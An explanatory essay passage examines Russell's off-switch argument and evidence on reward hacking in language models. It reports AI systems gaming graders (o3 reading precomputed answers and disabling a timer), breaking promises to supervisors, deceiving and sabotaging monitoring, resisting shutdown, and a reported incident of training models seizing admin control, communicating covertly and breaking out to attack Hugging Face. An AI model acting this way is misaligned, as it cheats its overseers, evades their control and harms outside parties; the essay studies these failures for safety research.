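Designers cannot solve this by making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is useless to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### When the robot knows more than the person

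Russell's own group has shown that deference can fail even when the person never makes a mistake. In a game from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has code for deleting files from a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

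| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time. If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person would allow only the matching combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. But Garber and colleagues show that partial communication can make the assistant defer less, as can giving the person more information.

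Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a robot stops deferring once it has learned all it can about what the human wants, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose Alice errs 5% of the time, so waiting is worth 16.7 to Rob. If Rob can disable its switch, work out exactly what she wants from her past bookings and then decide, it gets 18. A robot that expects to learn this later has reason to avoid shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that their result assumes the off switch is the robot's only source of information.

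Defenders of Russell's argument can reply that a robot that has really learned Alice's preferences, including how she feels about disabled switches, will do what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even if a robot knows her utility function exactly, she may know some fact about the world that it doesn't, which is a reason to keep the switch.

These replies assume that the robot learns the right thing. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI that is meant to serve human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips, and is unsure only which color people like best. It could keep asking people about colors without ever considering whether they want paperclips.

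### When its starting assumptions are wrong

Carey works out what happens when a programmer makes an error in a robot's model of what people value. In the example, a plan is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50 to a person, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. A robot with this error carries out the plan whatever people tell it, because it considers only +2 and +54 possible, and both are higher than 1. The person therefore has a 5% chance of losing 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5, more than people can make up by giving the robot instructions.

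Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the robot has to obey, the person can order the safe alternative and then a shutdown, which has an expected value of 0.9. But a robot that can avoid situations where the switch works will do so. Carey therefore recommends a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the program is wrong, and a design that gives the robot no reason to remove the module.

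Smitha Milli, Russell and colleagues have proposed a different safeguard. Their robot follows orders for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on. This would catch many errors, but Carey describes a case it would miss, in which a robot that cannot tell two actions apart, such as shutting down and continuing, would judge its predictions perfect.

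Neth reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a programming error. People lie, deceive themselves and send misleading signals, so a capable robot will give some probability to Alice's answer being wrong. In Neth's example, with values from −10 to +90, Rob will book without asking if that probability is above about 1.2%. Whether Rob defers therefore depends on its starting beliefs, and designers may find those beliefs as hard to specify as the objective that the beliefs were supposed to replace.

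A defender of Russell can answer that a robot should be far less certain about drastic plans than about hotels. If the robot believes a plan's value could range from −1,000 to +1,020, it defers to the person unless the person is wrong almost half the time. This is a good reason to design robots to consider a wide range of possible values for irreversible actions, but designers still have to make the range wide enough in the right cases.

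Neth also questions the theory of rational choice behind the theorem. An agent that maximizes expected utility, and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes's rule, can never expect to do worse by receiving free information. But an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, and an agent that allows for errors in its own updating can have reason to refuse information. Neth's examples show that uncertainty alone does not provide the guarantee Russell wants, though they do not show that uncertain robots would often resist shutdown.

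### Deference by priority

People's incomplete preferences cause a further problem. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider someone who must choose between options they cannot compare, and who may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes complete preferences treats these reversals as errors, which weakens its reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues would let people decline to rank such options. They also prove that, when people are boundedly rational, a robot will remain under human supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want, which supports Russell's second principle.

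For shutdown, they propose a strict priority under which no amount of success at a task can make up for evading a person's order to shut down. A coffee robot with this priority would not evade the order, however many more cups it could make by doing so. The designers build in this priority, and it does not follow from uncertainty about preferences, so the proposal partly returns to LeCun's idea of built-in safeguards.

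Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Together with some other conditions, this makes an agent ignore the probability of an earlier or later shutdown when it compares its options. Disabling the switch raises the coffee robot's expected reward only by making an early shutdown less likely, so a robot trained this way would ignore the gain of 0.01. If this worked, designers could keep a fixed objective and still switch the robot off. That would challenge Russell's fifth step, although a robot with an incomplete objective could still do harm before anyone noticed.

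### Whether Russell's machine has a fixed objective too

Russell's machine does not fully know its objective, but "satisfy human preferences" is still a fixed objective. Spizzirri therefore groups assistance games with other methods that optimize toward a fixed formal account of human values. By the logic of step four, Russell's machine would have a reason to stop anyone from giving it a different objective.

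Defenders of Russell's argument can answer that this objective refers to what people want. If Alice wants to reprogram Rob, her wish is evidence that reprogramming is good for her, so Rob has the same reason to let her reprogram it as to let her switch it off. But Rob interprets her wish using its starting beliefs and its model of how her behavior reveals her preferences. If these are badly wrong, Rob may have no reason to let her correct them.

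## Whether today's language models have fixed objectives

The first step of Russell's argument, that researchers build AI on the standard model, fits a language model such as ChatGPT less well than it fits a route planner or a chess program. ChatGPT's developers write down fixed objectives, but they use them to train the model, and the trained model may pursue something else or nothing in particular.

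### Where a fixed objective enters

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, and predicts each next word. The training objective, the quantity the learning algorithm improves, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next. For example, −ln p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's billions of parameters to lower this average.

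Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-authored, points out two flaws in this second stage. A model can earn good ratings by fooling the raters, and it has little incentive to stay uncertain about what a user wants or to ask.

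Where a program can check the answers, developers use an automatic grader instead. Suppose a model attempts a programming task eight times, and the grader gives 1 point to any attempt that passes a set of tests. Two attempts pass, one that solves the problem and one that just lists the outputs the tests expect. The algorithm makes both kinds of attempt more likely because they received the same score.

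Every stage therefore has a fixed, known objective, and step one is true of the training process. But the finished model does not use that objective when it runs. It computes the next word from its parameters, and nobody can identify a goal by inspecting them. Training can also produce the right behavior for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, which looked the same as long as the coin was on the right.

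### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that the reward in training shapes a model but doesn't normally become its goal. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it has no particular reason to, because training has only strengthened its pursuit of trash. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success but did not produce people who care about that above all else.

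*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a 2026 episode at OpenAI that is consistent with this. OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began to bring them up all the time. Nobody had written goblins into the objective, and the models seem to have picked up a verbal habit rather than a desire for high scores.

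Turner's argument is about a common family of training methods. He suspects that a program is more likely to optimize its reward if it relies heavily on searching through options while it runs. If he is right, Russell's argument applies better to the planning systems LeCun wants to build than to language models.

Turner has also withdrawn one of his reasons. In 2022 he assumed that a system would learn to care about things like trash long before it knew what reward was. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any tendency to think about it. In a later essay, he says reward-seeking is more likely than he thought in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. He distinguishes reward-seeking from finding unintended ways to complete a task, which he agrees is common, and cites an Anthropic experiment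 in which a model modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

If Turner is right, Russell has described the wrong failure. Russell wrote in 2022 that the dangerous objectives "will be ones that we ourselves have inserted", but nobody inserts a language model's goals. This is a fair criticism of step one, but it weakens step four less, because a machine can have reason to avoid shutdown wherever its goal came from. A goal that emerged in training might even be worse, since people could not read it to find the mistake.

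Russell can't assume that today's language models have one stable goal and plan competently to achieve it. His calculation for the coffee robot depends on that assumption, but a trained model might instead have a collection of habits that change with the context. In comments on the 2019 debate between Russell and LeCun, Turner makes the related complaint that the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that training produces power-seeking. Estimating those probabilities partly requires experiments.

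### What Russell makes of language models

Russell did not expect systems like today's language models to dominate. In 2022 he thought it likely that over the coming decade the field would move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one large neural network learns the whole task from data, and return to systems with separate, well-defined parts based on logic and probability. Such systems would probably have an explicit objective that people could inspect. He acknowledged that many disagreed with his forecast, and more than four years later, this has not happened. Laidlaw and colleagues call pretraining followed by fine-tuning and human feedback the dominant way to build general assistants, and developers have since added much more reinforcement learning.

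By 2023 Russell was stressing how little anyone knows about language models. "We don't know if they reason", he told CNN (2023), adding that we also don't know whether they have learned internal goals or what these might be. This worry differs from the one about King Midas, who knew what he had asked for. One way a model might acquire goals is through imitation alone, because much of the text it learns to predict comes from people who are trying to persuade, sell or win.

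Russell returned to the older argument in October 2026. OpenAI had just called off the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In a longer account of the interview by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said he had first used the term "alignment" in this sense in 2014 and now regretted it, because people took it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want. He considers that unattainable and also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

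One of Russell's examples of the standard model was a chess game. He criticized a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. He would prefer mandatory government certification before release, as with passenger aircraft.

None of this answers Turner, since a language model's goals, unlike a chess program's objective, are not explicit. The withdrawal supports both sides of Russell's dispute with LeCun, because a leading company had again failed to get the behavior it wanted, but it found out in testing and held the model back.

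### Whether more capable models cheat more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested step three on reinforcement learners in four simulated environments. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents of different capacities on them, and scored the agents on the true reward. In a traffic simulation, for example, the true reward combined commute time with acceleration (a proxy for carbon emissions), and a flawed version weighted the two incorrectly. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward dropped suddenly once the agents passed a certain capacity.

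Language models now show similar behavior on programming tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that when OpenAI's o3 model was asked to write a fast program, it searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring code had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled the timer. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, and did so in every run of one of them. The research tasks may have been harder, and they let the model see the whole scoring function.

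METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan for the fast program fit the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs with the original instructions, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer likely intended. o3's behavior is a small-scale version of what Brooks thought incoherent, a program that understands that people don't want something and does it anyway. METR cautions that a model might treat such tasks as games where unconventional solutions are welcome. It also notes that o3 received no reward during these evaluations, so the cheating is probably a habit from training.

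Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models act only out of habit. They took versions of o3 saved early and late in a training run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and in the other's these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

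| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version therefore acted largely on what it believed the grader wanted, even against its developers' wishes. This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward the standard model, by making the training objective something close to a goal. It does not refute Turner, because the model did not try to tamper with the reward, and Højmark and colleagues cannot tell whether it valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also tested only a few situations, mostly in programming.

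Rogero summarizes a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to reward hack, or cheat to earn reward, also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better, although it is an incomplete remedy. The same reward can therefore produce a different model when the instructions change, which supports Turner's distinction.

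In the newest measurements, the rate of violations rises and then falls. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used AI judges to examine 3,810 successful attempts at five sets of tasks. They counted an attempt as a violation only if the record showed a way around the task, an intention to use it, and a connection to the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the share of solved tasks with at least one violation changed as follows:

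| Developer | Earlier model | Highest rate | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Most of the drop came from models no longer looking up the correct solution in the project's stored history. A model that stops cheating may fail a task, which removes the task from the calculation, but this explains little of the drop. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models solved, the rate fell from 67% to 11%. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment, because the models may have had different access to the project history and the internet.

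Other comparisons conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. *SpecBench* (2026) compares scores on tests that a model can see with scores on hidden ones, and finds a smaller gap for stronger models, though never zero. Two other studies that Rogero reviews find that more capable models cheat more, with exceptions for one developer's models in each. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes and found that a model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another. The kind of training may matter more than capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version with added reinforcement learning, cheated 13.9% of the time.

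These comparisons test step three less well than the study by Pan and colleagues, who kept each flawed reward the same while capability increased. Developers of language models change the graders, the training data and the model together, so the rate of cheating may fall only because they repaired the objective. Step three also concerns how much harm a machine does, which can rise even as the machine cheats less often.

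The most serious case so far happened at OpenAI in July 2026. According to Rogero, models in training had spent over two months exploiting an internal software system to exchange messages, and eventually gained administrative control of it. OpenAI revoked their access and fixed the weaknesses but continued the training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate, and soon they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Step four predicts that models will gain access and get around restrictions to score well, whether or not anyone can say what goal the models had. In laboratory tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, but the results depend heavily on the instructions and the setup.

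### Whether better graders and written rules are enough

A developer could accept all this evidence and still see an engineering problem. Companies can repair their graders, write rules for how models should behave, and train models to follow them. METR thinks that more training of this kind, in more varied situations, may be enough to stop models from exploiting automatic scoring. OpenAI's results give this view some support. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists grading among its improvements and reports about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks.

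Paul Christiano helped invent training from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. According to Patel's summary of their November interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he expects repaired loopholes and better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. He gives superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if development does not slow.

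Repairs can also leave gaps, much as LeCun's penalties would. Luo and colleagues removed the stored solution from one programming task, and the original exploit failed when they replayed it. In seven new attempts, however, one model found a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. Punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. METR would rather repair the scoring code than punish the model. Højmark and colleagues add that a model that tries to please graders will also do well on alignment tests, so good results don't show why it behaves well.

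### How far Russell's alternative has come

Laidlaw and colleagues built the largest assistance game so far, in a version of Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. With ten types of block, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The person and the assistant share a reward of +1 for each block they place or remove correctly and −1 for each mistake.

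A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, the assistant lost points because most of its guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these estimates to choose moves.

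With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues also fine-tuned an assistant on human examples, as in the early stages of training a language model. That assistant built 3% of the house and saved the person about four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

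This shows that a machine can be useful while it is uncertain about its goal, even when there are too many possible goals to list. It does not test Russell's claim about control, because the game has no off switch and the assistant can do little harm. The goals are also much simpler than human preferences. Each is a complete plan that the player can see, and a program can count how many blocks are wrong.

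Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models to future work. They suggest treating a conversation as the game, with one language model playing a person who has a task in mind and another judging whether the assistant has completed it. The assistant would then have reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive the person, since the judge would know the real task. For programming, they suggest scoring the assistant on tests the person can't see. But a judge or a set of tests is still a fixed grader, and a capable assistant might learn to exploit it.
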